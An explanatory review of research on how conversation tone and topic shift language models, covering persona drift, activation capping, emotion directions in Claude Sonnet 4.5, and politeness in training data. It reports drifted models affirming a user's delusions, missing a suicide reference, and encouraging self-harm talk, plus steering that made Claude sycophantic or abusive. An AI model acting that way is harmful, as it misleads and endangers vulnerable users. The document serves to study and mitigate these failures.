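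Stress alone doesn't seem to be enough to cause drift either. In one coding topic, a student is anxious because the teaching assistants are fully booked and a partner is counting on the work. In a writing topic, an editor's mind is racing three hours before a print deadline. Coding conversations still stayed near the assistant end. But the simulated users were supposed to mention feelings only if this would get them better help, so much of that stress may never have appeared in their messages.

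The philosophical conversations show that a model can drift without emotional disclosure from the user. Their sample user is a media artist in a playful, speculative mood with no personal troubles, and Llama drifted furthest on this subject. However, some of the messages that press a model about its nature are confrontational, and the study didn't compare them with gentle questions on the same topic.

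In therapy-like conversations, the effect of the subject can't be separated from the effect of disclosure, because users who discuss their problems necessarily disclose them. The missing comparison would use one request, such as how to prepare for a difficult talk with a supervisor, in four versions: plain, rude, with a disclosure, and both. The cause would be the disclosure if only the versions containing it lowered the projection, and the subject if the plain version lowered it as much.

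A lower projection may also partly reflect style. The activations come from the reply itself, and a good answer to a grieving person contains fewer checklists than a good answer to a programmer. However, therapists were among the roles that the base models took up when pushed towards the assistant end. A model can respond to someone's feelings in a professional or an intimate manner, and in the transcripts that Lu and colleagues chose to publish, the models ended up responding intimately.

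### From drift to harmful replies

In one of those transcripts, Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever, and missed a possible reference to suicide. In another, a user said their family was worried about their theories of AI consciousness, and Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. In a third, Llama encouraged a user who was talking about leaving the world behind. Projections were low by then in all three conversations. These are selected cases with simulated users, so they show that such replies happen but not how often.

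In a larger test, Lu and colleagues had the model play one of the 275 characters in each of 2,750 opening exchanges, then followed each exchange with 440 harmful questions. The further the opening reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for 15 to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies at the assistant end. The character also matters, as the demon gives more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the assistant. The distance here came from instructions to play a character, so the test doesn't directly measure what happens after an emotional conversation has moved a model equally far.

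### Limiting the activations

The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, activation capping, sets a minimum projection. Whenever the activations fall below it, the software adds just enough of the axis to bring them back:

new activations = old activations + (minimum − projection) × *v*

Suppose the minimum in the invented example is 3. The reply at (4, 2) has a projection of 4.0, so it stays as it is. The reply at (3, −1) has a projection of 1.0, which is 2 short, so the software adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (4.2, 0.6), whose projection is exactly 3. In practice, the researchers did this for every token in 8 neighbouring layers of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

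The researchers tested the method on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, according to the paper, or roughly 50%, according to Anthropic's summary. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional understanding didn't fall overall, and a few rose slightly. When they replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages, the capped models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people.

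Capping may reduce performance somewhat more than these results suggest. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the one that did best on these same prompts and tests, so some of its success could be luck. The emotional test had only 171 items, and it measures whether a model understands feelings, not whether a distressed person finds its replies comforting. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, so users of commercial chatbots can't apply it themselves.

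Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that acts only outside the normal range, but the chosen limit looks stricter. It was the 25th percentile of projections in the researchers' collection of replies. They appear to count percentiles from the assistant end, since they call the 1st percentile stricter still. They also say that the usual assistant's average reply lies at about this limit. If so, capping would also adjust around half of the model's ordinary replies, though mostly by small amounts.

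### Real coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found a kind of drift in coding sessions too, although coding had looked safe in the simulations. They collected 57 long working sessions, 48 of them in software engineering, from users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. At various points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated personal question in the copy, and then discarded the copy. The control was meaningless filler text of the same length.

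A model asked for its favourite programming language might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might name Python and explain why. Another model scored such answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). In tests on one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session's real work than after filler.

The shift had often appeared by the earliest point tested and didn't grow steadily, so session length is not the main cause. Shuffled or unrelated sessions produced a similar shift, which suggests that any real work in the context is enough to cause it. A short exchange reminding the model of its role restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured, but placebo exchanges suggest that the interruption itself may account for much of the recovery.

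The two studies are compatible. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was answering coding questions, and Ding and colleagues judged its answers to personal questions afterwards. Naming a favourite language is also a much smaller departure from the assistant persona than promising to be with somebody forever. But the smaller departure can still cause practical problems. In chats without tools, the same session histories made some models ignore a required output format and write longer answers.

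### Conversations between models

Conversations can also drift when no human takes part. Ko and Geiping recount that when Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely in tests, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly more positive tone than the other used, and these small increases add up.

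In a study published in June 2026, Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns. Every model started from the same opening statement, but each gradually moved into its own style. The researchers call these end states attractors. The pattern remained when they replaced the supporter and opponent with two neutral participants, and when they repeated some of the debates.

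Their main measure of how distinct the end states are is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they take any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the formula works out as:

score = (own spread + other model's spread + squared distance between the centres) ÷ own spread

This score is always above 1 if the other model's replies vary at all, and it would be 2 for two models whose replies have the same average and the same spread. Four of the eight models scored below 2. The differences in behaviour are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for the next-highest model, and its partners began to do it more. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than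 when each debated a copy of itself, so most of the difference between them remained.

The text that models write for each other can therefore be enough to cause drift, even without a vulnerable or provocative user. But a model that drifts doesn't necessarily end up far from the assistant persona. Ko and Geiping compared the meaning of the replies, not activations, and some models may simply have settled into their ordinary manner. The models' opinions also didn't generally become more extreme when they had no side to defend, which is evidence against the idea that talking to a copy always amplifies a model's existing tendencies.

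The same effect could have contributed to the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, since their "users" were language models with their own tendencies. Results were similar with three different models in that role, so no single model's quirks can explain them. Researchers would need conversations with real people to measure how much of the drift remains.

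## Emotion representations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Assistant Axis measures how far a reply is from a model's usual character, but not which emotion the reply conveys. In a study published in April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for particular emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and showed that steering along them changes what the model writes. A user's tone could affect the reply by changing the model's activations along these directions.

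### Directions for 171 emotions

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, including "happy", "brooding" and "smug". For each emotion, Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories about a character who felt it, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a cancelled party, for a total of 205,200. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. Each emotion's direction is the average activation for its stories minus the average across all emotions. The Assistant Axis is also a difference between two averages.

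The researchers skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, since the emotion might not be clear yet. They also removed the patterns that varied most when the model read emotionless dialogues, because these were unrelated to emotion. They took most of their readings from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

The main differences between the directions match those that psychologists find between human emotions. The strongest component runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlates at 0.81 with how pleasant people found each emotion, based on the 45 words they had rated in an older study. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check, and expected that much simpler methods might find a similar structure.

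### Meaning or vocabulary

The instructions for the stories banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so that the directions would capture the emotion and not just its name. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows that this isn't enough. Stories about grief share other vocabulary, even if none of them contains the word "grief". Barenholtz used static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. A text is represented by the average of its words' vectors, regardless of their order. Barenholtz computed emotion directions from the word vectors for 709 stories about 12 emotions, which a different model had written under the same ban. On new topics, these directions picked the right emotion for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common emotion.

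The better tests keep the wording almost constant. In one, the user reports taking a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading for "afraid" just before the reply went up and the reading for "calm" went down. In another version, the user feels great and wants more Tylenol. The reading for "terrified" was higher for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, but only in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with the rest of the message. Since this user feels great, the model must have been assessing the situation and not just the user's mood.

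Sofroniew and colleagues also compared text about people "feeling" an emotion with text about people "not feeling" it. In early layers, the emotion word produced similar readings in both cases. By the late layers, the reading for the negated emotion had dropped to nearly zero. Averaged word vectors would barely change if a single number were changed or a "not" were added, and Barenholtz agrees that they can't be used to test the results for doses.

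### From a sad message to a warm reply

In one example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a user writes "Everything is just terrible right now." The model's later layers combine the words into a representation of the situation. The "loving" direction becomes active before the model generates its first word, so the model has in effect already prepared a caring answer. The direction is active again while the model writes its sympathetic reply.

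This also happens when the user isn't sad. The researchers tried eight other messages, including a complaint about a useless answer, a plan to drive all night without sleep, and a remark about 3,000-year-old honey. In every case, the "loving" reading rose substantially between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Much of the activity in the sad example may therefore reflect Claude's usual manner towards anybody.

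Another comparison shows the effect of the user's mood more clearly. In two versions of a message, the user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Just before the reply, the reading for "happy" was substantially higher in the "good" version. The effect of that one changed word lasted through the whole description of the party, mostly in the later layers.

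For the eight messages, the readings just before the reply predicted the emotions in its first 20 tokens well, with a correlation of 0.87. The readings at the end of the user's message predicted them less well, with a correlation of 0.59, and had a correlation of only 0.11 with the readings just before the reply. If all three figures came from a single set of data, 0.59 would be the highest value mathematically possible given the other two. The researchers may have used different selections of emotions for them, so the exact values are less reliable than their order. Claude's constant warmth could also account for part of the 0.87.

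The same mechanism can lead the model to mirror the user's emotion or to counterbalance it, depending on which response it has learned to predict in that situation. The model prepared an excited answer when a user was excited, but a calm one when a user criticised it.

### Two speakers and no lasting mood

To separate the emotions of the two speakers, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the human and the AI each had a randomly chosen emotion. They computed one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. For a given emotion, the two directions were almost unrelated. But the direction for an angry speaker was nearly the same whether the human or the AI was speaking, and the results were similar when they replaced the two labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude seems to represent its own character's emotions in the same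 way as anyone else's. A high reading for "angry" while the model processes a rude message therefore measures the user's anger, and doesn't mean that the assistant is about to be angry.

The readings are also mostly local, meaning that they reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. When Claude writes a story, the readings follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's when the story ends.

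The researchers looked for a longer-lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters showed their emotion, hid it, or talked about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings showed little clear emotion, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

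There is no good evidence that an insult puts Claude in a bad mood that lasts for the rest of the conversation. But the insult stays in the context, and attention, the mechanism that lets the model draw on earlier text, makes it available for every token the model writes. In the model's answers, this could look just like a mood. Sofroniew and colleagues add that a lasting state could exist in a form their methods would miss.

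### Steering preferences, agreement and warmth

The evidence so far is only correlational, so the researchers also steered the model. They first measured its preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose one from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Scores tended to rise with activation of the "blissful" direction (r = 0.71) and fall with activation of the "hostile" direction (r = −0.74).

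They then added an emotion direction while the model read half of the activities, and left the other half alone. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would now win 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 emotions they tried, the effect of steering closely tracked each emotion's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). The effect therefore depends on which emotion is added, not only on how strongly it is added.

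However, the pushes were very large, with a strength of 0.5, or half the typical size of the activations. The natural readings for "blissful" ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 across the 64 activities. If these are on the same scale, as seems likely, the push was about nine times the natural range. Strong steering also changed how the model interpreted the activity. At a strength of 0.3, it called defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud. The preference results therefore show that the directions can affect choices, but not how much they do in ordinary conversation.

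The researchers used weaker steering, up to 0.1, to test agreement and harshness. In the test, users made implausible claims, and Claude could push back or give in.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Harshness |
|---|---|---|
| Towards happy, loving or calm | Rises | |
| Away from happy, loving or calm | Falls | Rises |
| Towards desperate, angry or afraid | Mixed | Rises |

In one example, a user believed their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely offered coincidence and selective memory as explanations, and suggested testing the belief with a dated painting. With "loving" at +0.1, it told the user that artists often see what's coming, and called the ability a gift. With "loving" at −0.1, it made much the same arguments as the unsteered model, but more bluntly. With "calm" at −0.1, it swore at the user, said they were having a breakdown,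 and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist.

This result is the study's most relevant to tone because it connects warmth and agreement inside the model. Earlier experiments found that models agree more with users who describe their emotions. Activity in the "loving" direction could be part of the reason, but nobody has shown this. Researchers would have to remove the extra "loving" activity that an emotional message causes and check whether the extra agreement disappears.

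### Politeness and the model's "good mood"

Some commentators took the study as support for being nice to chatbots. Platformer's *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot* described the study as lending "scientific weight" to the theory that chatbots work better when people are nice to them. Machajewski (2026) wrote in *Why Saying “Thank You” to Your Chatbot Might Actually Make It Work* that a model's answers tend to be better when the model is in something like a "good mood".

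For that to be true, polite wording would have to activate positive emotion directions, and that activity would have to improve the work. The study provides only partial evidence for the first step and almost none for the second:

| Link | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|
| Emotional content of a message changes the readings before the reply | Measured |
| "Please" or "thank you" changes them when the task stays the same | Not measured |
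| Positive directions change preferences and agreement | Measured by steering |
| Positive directions make answers to ordinary tasks more accurate | Not measured |
| Polite users get better work because of these directions | Not measured |

The messages in the study are about a dead dog, a lost job or a child's first steps. They differ in much more than courtesy, so we can't tell from them how "could you please" affects a request for a spreadsheet formula. Steering along some directions changed how often the model misbehaved in tests, but those tests didn't measure the quality of its ordinary work.

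If kindness did activate the "happy" and "loving" directions, the steering results suggest that it would also make Claude more sycophantic. A user who wants an honest opinion of a business plan would then get a worse answer by being nice. The preference results don't show that kindness improves Claude's work either, because preferring a task isn't the same as doing it well, and the researchers steered the model while it read particular options, not while it carried out a whole task.

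Politeness has small and inconsistent effects on accuracy in other models, so there may be little improvement to explain. *Does it matter if you're polite to Claude?*, a small hobby experiment, tested Sonnet 4.5 with seven tones from friendly to hostile. Every answer was correct in every tone, so the tasks were too easy to reveal any benefit of politeness. A proper test would use harder tasks and record the emotion readings as well as the scores. If polite prompts did better, researchers could then cancel the change in the readings and see whether the advantage went away.

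### Functional emotions and feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that come from internal representations of an emotion and resemble those of a person influenced by that emotion. They say this doesn't imply subjective experience, and that their work doesn't address whether a language model could have it. A high reading for "loving" can therefore help predict what Claude will write, but it isn't evidence that Claude feels love.

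In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even calling Claude's emotions "functional" is an overstatement. They say that emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising how the mind deals with it, and that Claude shows at best the first. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions for the whole episode. In Claude, they argue, the emotion directions affect the output in the same way as any other feature of the context. They would call these directions learned representations of emotion concepts. Their objection doesn't rest on Claude's lack of a body or conscious feeling.

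The lack of a lasting state in Claude supports Goldenberg and Gross's view. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that persistence may be the wrong criterion for a system that can look up earlier text whenever it needs to. Goldenberg and Gross's claim that nothing in the model corresponds to a narrowing of attention goes beyond the evidence. A language model's attention depends on its activations, so an emotion direction could affect which parts of the context the model uses, but the study didn't measure this. The dispute is mostly about what should be called an "emotion". An explanation of tone effects doesn't depend on settling it, because both sides accept that the representations exist and affect the output.

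### What pretraining supplied and post-training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude largely inherited the emotion directions from pretraining. A model that predicts human writing benefits from representing emotions, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. To test whether Claude inherited the directions, the researchers applied them to the base model and compared the two models' readings just before the reply. The correlation was 0.83 for neutral messages and 0.67 for emotionally challenging ones. This comparison assumes each direction means the same thing in both models, which they didn't test directly.

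Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, avoids that assumption by computing new directions in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. He had Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories with the original instructions. The strongest component again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and its correlation with the human ratings was 0.72. A model with no assistant training can therefore have similarly organised emotion directions. Part of this structure is present before the model processes any context, since the correlation was already 0.48 in its fixed representations of single tokens. Hollowell didn't steer Gemma, so his results don't show that its directions affect what it writes. But he notes that the original study did steer Claude's base model, and that this shifted its preferences too.

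Post-training changed how active the directions are. Just before a reply, directions for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" were more active in the finished model than in the base model. Directions for outwardly expressive emotions were less active, whether pleasant ("playful", "exuberant") or unpleasant ("spiteful", "obstinate"). When a user called Claude basically perfect, the base model wrote that it was flattered, though not perfect. The finished model disagreed and wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable, and its "happy" and "jubilant" directions were less active than the base model's.

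This fits the idea that post-training makes a model less likely to match an excited or hostile user. But post-training seems to have mostly made Claude more subdued with everyone, rather than teaching it a special reaction to emotional users. The changes followed nearly the same pattern for neutral messages as for challenging ones (r = 0.90), and were only somewhat larger for the challenging ones.

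## Politeness and rudeness in the training text

If Claude inherited its emotion directions from its pretraining text, its reactions to tone may come from that text too. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training data. They can study the kinds of text that models learn from, and they can search the training data of a few open models. Still, nobody appears to have traced an effect of politeness to particular documents.

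### Requests on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange

The Stanford politeness corpus shows how people word requests to each other online. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, collected 35,661 requests from the pages where Wikipedia editors leave each other messages, and 373,519 from comments on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For 10,957 of the requests, five people each rated the politeness on a slider. The researchers put all the raters on a common scale, on which an average request scores 0 and the standard deviation is 0.7. These are the results for some common markers in the Wikipedia requests:

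| Marker | Average score | Share in the politest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks or appreciation | 0.87 | 78% |
| "Please" inside a sentence | 0.49 | 57% |
| "Could you" or "would you" | 0.47 | 52% |
| Apology | 0.36 | 53% |
| "Can you" or "will you" | 0.09 | 27% |
| "Please" at the start of a sentence | −0.30 | 22% |
| "You" at the start of a sentence | −0.30 | 17% |
| "In fact" and similar phrases | −0.38 | 13% |

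The polite prompt in the Penn State and Wharton experiments, "Please answer the following question", starts with "please" and may not be polite at all by these ratings. The comparison is rough because every rated request had two sentences and ended with a question, so an opening "please" was usually in the sentence before the question, as in "Please do not remove warnings".

The raters agreed mainly about the rudest and politest requests. All five placed a request on the same side of the scale in 62% of cases in the rudest quarter and 51% in the politest, but in only 8% and 3% of cases in the two middle quarters. All the raters lived in the United States. Elsweiler and colleagues note that "please" is routine in British English, while Americans often avoid it when one speaker has power over the other.

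Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to score the politeness of the remaining requests from 0 to 1. Wikipedia editors who later won election as administrators averaged 0.46, and candidates who later lost averaged 0.37. After the election, the winners became less polite and the losers more polite. On Stack Overflow, the programming site, people who had asked the question averaged 0.65 in their comments, and everyone else averaged 0.52. Askers with a low reputation were slightly more polite than those with a high one (0.68 and 0.64). A model trained on such text could therefore associate courtesy with newcomers who need help.

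Business email also contains many polite sentences. In *Politeness Transfer*, Madaan, Setlur and colleagues (2020) ran a politeness classifier on 1.39 million sentences from emails at Enron, an American company. Over 270,000 sentences in the training data, which was 80% of the total, scored above 90%. That is about a quarter of the training data. The most common words in the lowest-scoring category were mostly ordinary words about the subject, not insults. A neutral request in human text is usually one without any markers of tone.

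### Chat logs

Conversations with chatbots can become training text too. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations recorded in 2023 on a free website that offered various models. They kept 295,000 after removing non-English conversations and prompts that scripts had probably sent. Users said "please" much more often in their second message than in their first, and less often after that. They thanked the model more and more often up to the fourth message, and typically did so in their last one. Most apologies came from the models, often as part of a refusal.

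Schneider and colleagues suggest that users start out treating the model as a machine and begin to treat it as a person once they have read its reply. Part of the rise in "please" may come from second messages being shorter, because the researchers divided the number of polite words by the length of the message. A single "please" is 1% of a 100-word message but 5% of a 20-word one.

The researchers also read 500 conversations in which OpenAI's moderation software had given at least one message a high toxicity score. Users were the main source of the toxicity, usually by asking for it or provoking it. Some swore at the model after a refusal or a useless answer. Models very rarely became toxic without prompting. The researchers disagreed with the software's rating in 8% of the conversations, including one where it had flagged a JavaScript programmer's question, "how can I remove these children?"

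Logs like these can enter a model's training in two ways. Developers can use them for supervised fine-tuning, and Schneider and colleagues point out that many chat datasets exist for this purpose. The new model learns to predict the old model's replies, so if the old model wrote longer replies to polite users, the new one may learn to do the same. Conversations that users post online can also end up in pretraining data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the user's messages as well, including the insults. Thanks at the end of a conversation can't teach it that courtesy leads to a better answer, because the thanks come after the answer.

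### What the filters remove

Before pretraining, developers usually filter web text for quality and sometimes for toxicity. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how much each kind of filter removes from C4, a large collection of English web pages. For toxicity, they used Perspective API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on people's identity. A limit of 0.9 removed 5% of C4, a limit of 0.5 removed 24%, and a limit of 0.3 removed 39%. Their quality filter favours text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It removed 9% at its mildest setting and 54% at its strictest.

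These percentages don't measure how much of the web is rude, because Perspective scores whole documents and responds to swearing and sex as well as hostility. In the Pile, another large collection, books scored as the most toxic part because of their strong language and erotic scenes, and they also scored high for quality. A condescending remark such as "I doubt you can even solve this" contains no bad words and could easily get a low toxicity score.

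Quality filters don't remove much toxic text either, since Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between low-quality and high-quality documents. But they can remove a lot of text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the web pages for OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, are the top 10% of a collection that had already gone through simpler filters. Nobody seems to have counted the polite and rude requests in the other 90%. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) warns that cruder methods, such as lists of banned words and minimum vote counts on Reddit, also bias the text in unintended ways.

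### Familiar wording

Such text could make a model answer a polite user differently in several ways. Polite wording might just be more familiar to the model. Polite requests in the text might be followed by better answers. Or the model might have learned how people generally treat each other and behave the same way.

Dobariya and Kumar mention familiarity as a possible explanation for their results but don't test it. The usual measure is perplexity, which *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines as the exponentiated average negative log-likelihood:

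perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)

Each *p* is the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. If the three tokens of a polite opening have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08, their product is 0.008 and the perplexity is 5, the same as if each token had been one of five equally likely options. An unusual insult whose tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.2 has a perplexity of 10.

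Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) found in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* that prompts with lower perplexity often work better. For each of several tasks, they wrote a few prompts and expanded them to about 100 or more by having GPT-3 paraphrase them and by translating them into other languages and back. When sorting news articles by topic, OPT 175B, a base model from Meta, got 41% right with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the prompts for this task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77. The correlation was much weaker for some other tasks, and it was slightly positive for film reviews (0.14) and offensive tweets (0.18).

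Perplexity is also only an indirect measure of what was in the model's training data. Gonen and colleagues searched OPT's training data for the 108 news prompts and found only nine word for word.

Research on dialects gives mixed support to the idea that models do worse because the wording is unfamiliar. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) converted exam questions into several English dialects, and Singaporean English raised perplexity and lowered accuracy the most. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) also found higher perplexity for African American English, but artificially altered prompts hurt performance less than prompts that people had rewritten in the dialect. The paper concludes that a poor grasp of the dialect isn't the only reason for the drop.

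The similarity hypothesis is the more general idea that models do better on tasks that resemble their training data. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found that it held when they translated a single task into other languages. A model trained mostly on English did best on the English version, and its accuracy fell as they translated more of each example. But across the different tasks of a standard benchmark, no measure of similarity correlated significantly with performance after correction for multiple tests, and the measures didn't correlate with each other. A task can also be hard when its text is familiar. The model could tell which of two forums a post came from, but could only guess whether it was written before or after noon.

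*LMD3* (2024) replies that the right measure of similarity could still explain a good deal. The translation result is more relevant to tone, because a tone experiment also keeps the task fixed and changes only the wording. But adding "could you please" changes a prompt far less than translating it into another language does.

A direct test would compare polite and rude prefixes with the same perplexity, and familiar and unfamiliar prefixes that are equally polite. If only familiarity matters, "Pray vouchsafe me a solution" should hurt performance as much as an equally surprising insult. The Penn State results are consistent with this, since long passages of flattery hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's performance more than threats did.

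The test would have to measure the prefix's perplexity separately, because the prefix may have little effect on the average over the whole prompt. Ten tokens with a perplexity of 100, placed before 90 tokens with a perplexity of 10, raise the perplexity of the whole prompt to only 12.6. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* avoids this problem by calculating how much of the difference in perplexity between two prompts comes from the words that matter.

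### Better answers to polite requests

People on a forum may answer a polite question more carefully and ignore a rude one. A model trained on the forum would then learn to predict a better answer after a polite question. The Stanford study doesn't show whether people on forums behave this way, because it measured requests and not the replies to them.

Researchers could test whether polite questions get more correct answers by scoring Stack Exchange questions for politeness and their answers for correctness. They would have to compare equally clear questions on the same subject, because the model can already detect both from the text, and politeness would help it predict the answer only if it added information. They wouldn't need to control for the asker's reputation if the training text doesn't show it. For example, if polite questions tend to come from beginners, whose questions tend to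 get correct answers because they are easy, the model may still learn to associate politeness with correct answers.

### Social norms

The training text also contains many stories, quarrels and advice columns in which people who are insulted become curt or stop helping. A model could reproduce this pattern in the assistant it is playing, even for a kind of question that nobody in the training text asked rudely.

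Some evidence suggests that a general concept of rudeness forms early in pretraining and carries over to the assistant. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. They had each version continue texts about a character called Alex, described as either rude or not, and used the difference in activations as a direction for impoliteness. They found such directions after about 0.22% of pretraining (about 13 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens). When they added these early directions to the activations of the finished instruct model, its own replies became ruder, even though the directions came from text about Alex.

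Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impolite direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because the example replies are polite, but they didn't test this by retraining the model on ruder examples. Their experiment also concerns how rude the model itself is, not how it reacts to a rude user.

Changing who receives the insult would help separate the effect of social norms from the effect of familiarity. A prompt could address "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" to the model, or have one character say it to another. The words are equally familiar in both cases, but they insult the model only in the first.

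An invented insult could separate the effect of social norms from that of learned pairings of polite questions and good answers. The prompt might explain that in the user's family "teaspoon" is the worst thing you can call a person, and then say "Answer this, you teaspoon." In the control version, "teaspoon" would be the highest praise. Forums have no record of how people respond to being called a teaspoon, so if a model did worse when the word was an insult, the difference would have to come from the meaning given in the prompt.

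### Models trained on altered text

A few experiments have changed the pretraining data and observed the effect on the model, but they changed the amount of toxic text, not politeness. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. These are some of the results for C4, compared with a model trained on all of it:

| Version of C4 | Data left | Change in question answering |
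|---|---|---|
| Without documents above 0.9 for toxicity | 95% | −0.7% |
| Without documents above 0.3 for toxicity | 61% | −2.7% |
| Without the least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |
| Mildest quality filter | 91% | +2.5% |
| Strictest quality filter | 46% | +0.7% |
| Without the highest-quality documents | 73% | −3.1% |

Heavy toxicity filtering made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Quality filtering made them write more toxic text and recognise it better. Leaving the books out of the Pile reduced toxic writing by 6.2%, while leaving out the social sources, which are only 1.2% of the data, made almost no difference.

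Removing toxic text also leaves less text to train on, which could explain some of the losses, but not why the models improved when the researchers removed the least toxic documents. The differences are small, though, and each version seems to have had only one pretraining run, so some of them may be due to chance. The researchers also fine-tuned every model on questions like those in the test before testing it, and they didn't vary the tone of the questions.

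Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus various amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Each mixture got two training runs. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 for text that the models wrote in response to one set of prompts:

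| Training text | No treatment | Told to be respectful | Weak steering | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 32.1 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| C4 with 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 29.1 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was initially more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but less toxic after every treatment. An instruction to be respectful lowered its toxicity score by 20.4 points, compared with 9.3 for the C4 model. On a second set of prompts, the reductions were 21.2 and 0.2 points, respectively. These results may come closest to showing that pretraining text affects how a model responds to words about manners, although the model was told to be respectful, not addressed respectfully.

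Li and colleagues attribute the result to the model seeing more examples of toxicity, which they say makes it represent toxicity more distinctly and so makes toxicity easier to suppress. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly better from the activations of a model trained with 4chan data. But they added the 4chan text to the same amount of C4, so the model also trained on more text overall and on more conversation. Adding an equal amount of text from a friendly forum would have been a useful control.

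With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that. The share of rude pages in the pretraining data therefore isn't a reliable guide to how rude a finished assistant will be.

### Tracing answers to documents

Models with open training data allow a more direct approach. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training data for passages that appear word for word in a reply. It works in five steps:

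1. It finds every stretch of the reply that also occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, one for every 20 tokens of the reply. To rank them, it multiplies together how common each token is, so long stretches with rare words come first.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and documents that appear twice.
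5. It sorts the documents by how relevant they are to the whole conversation.

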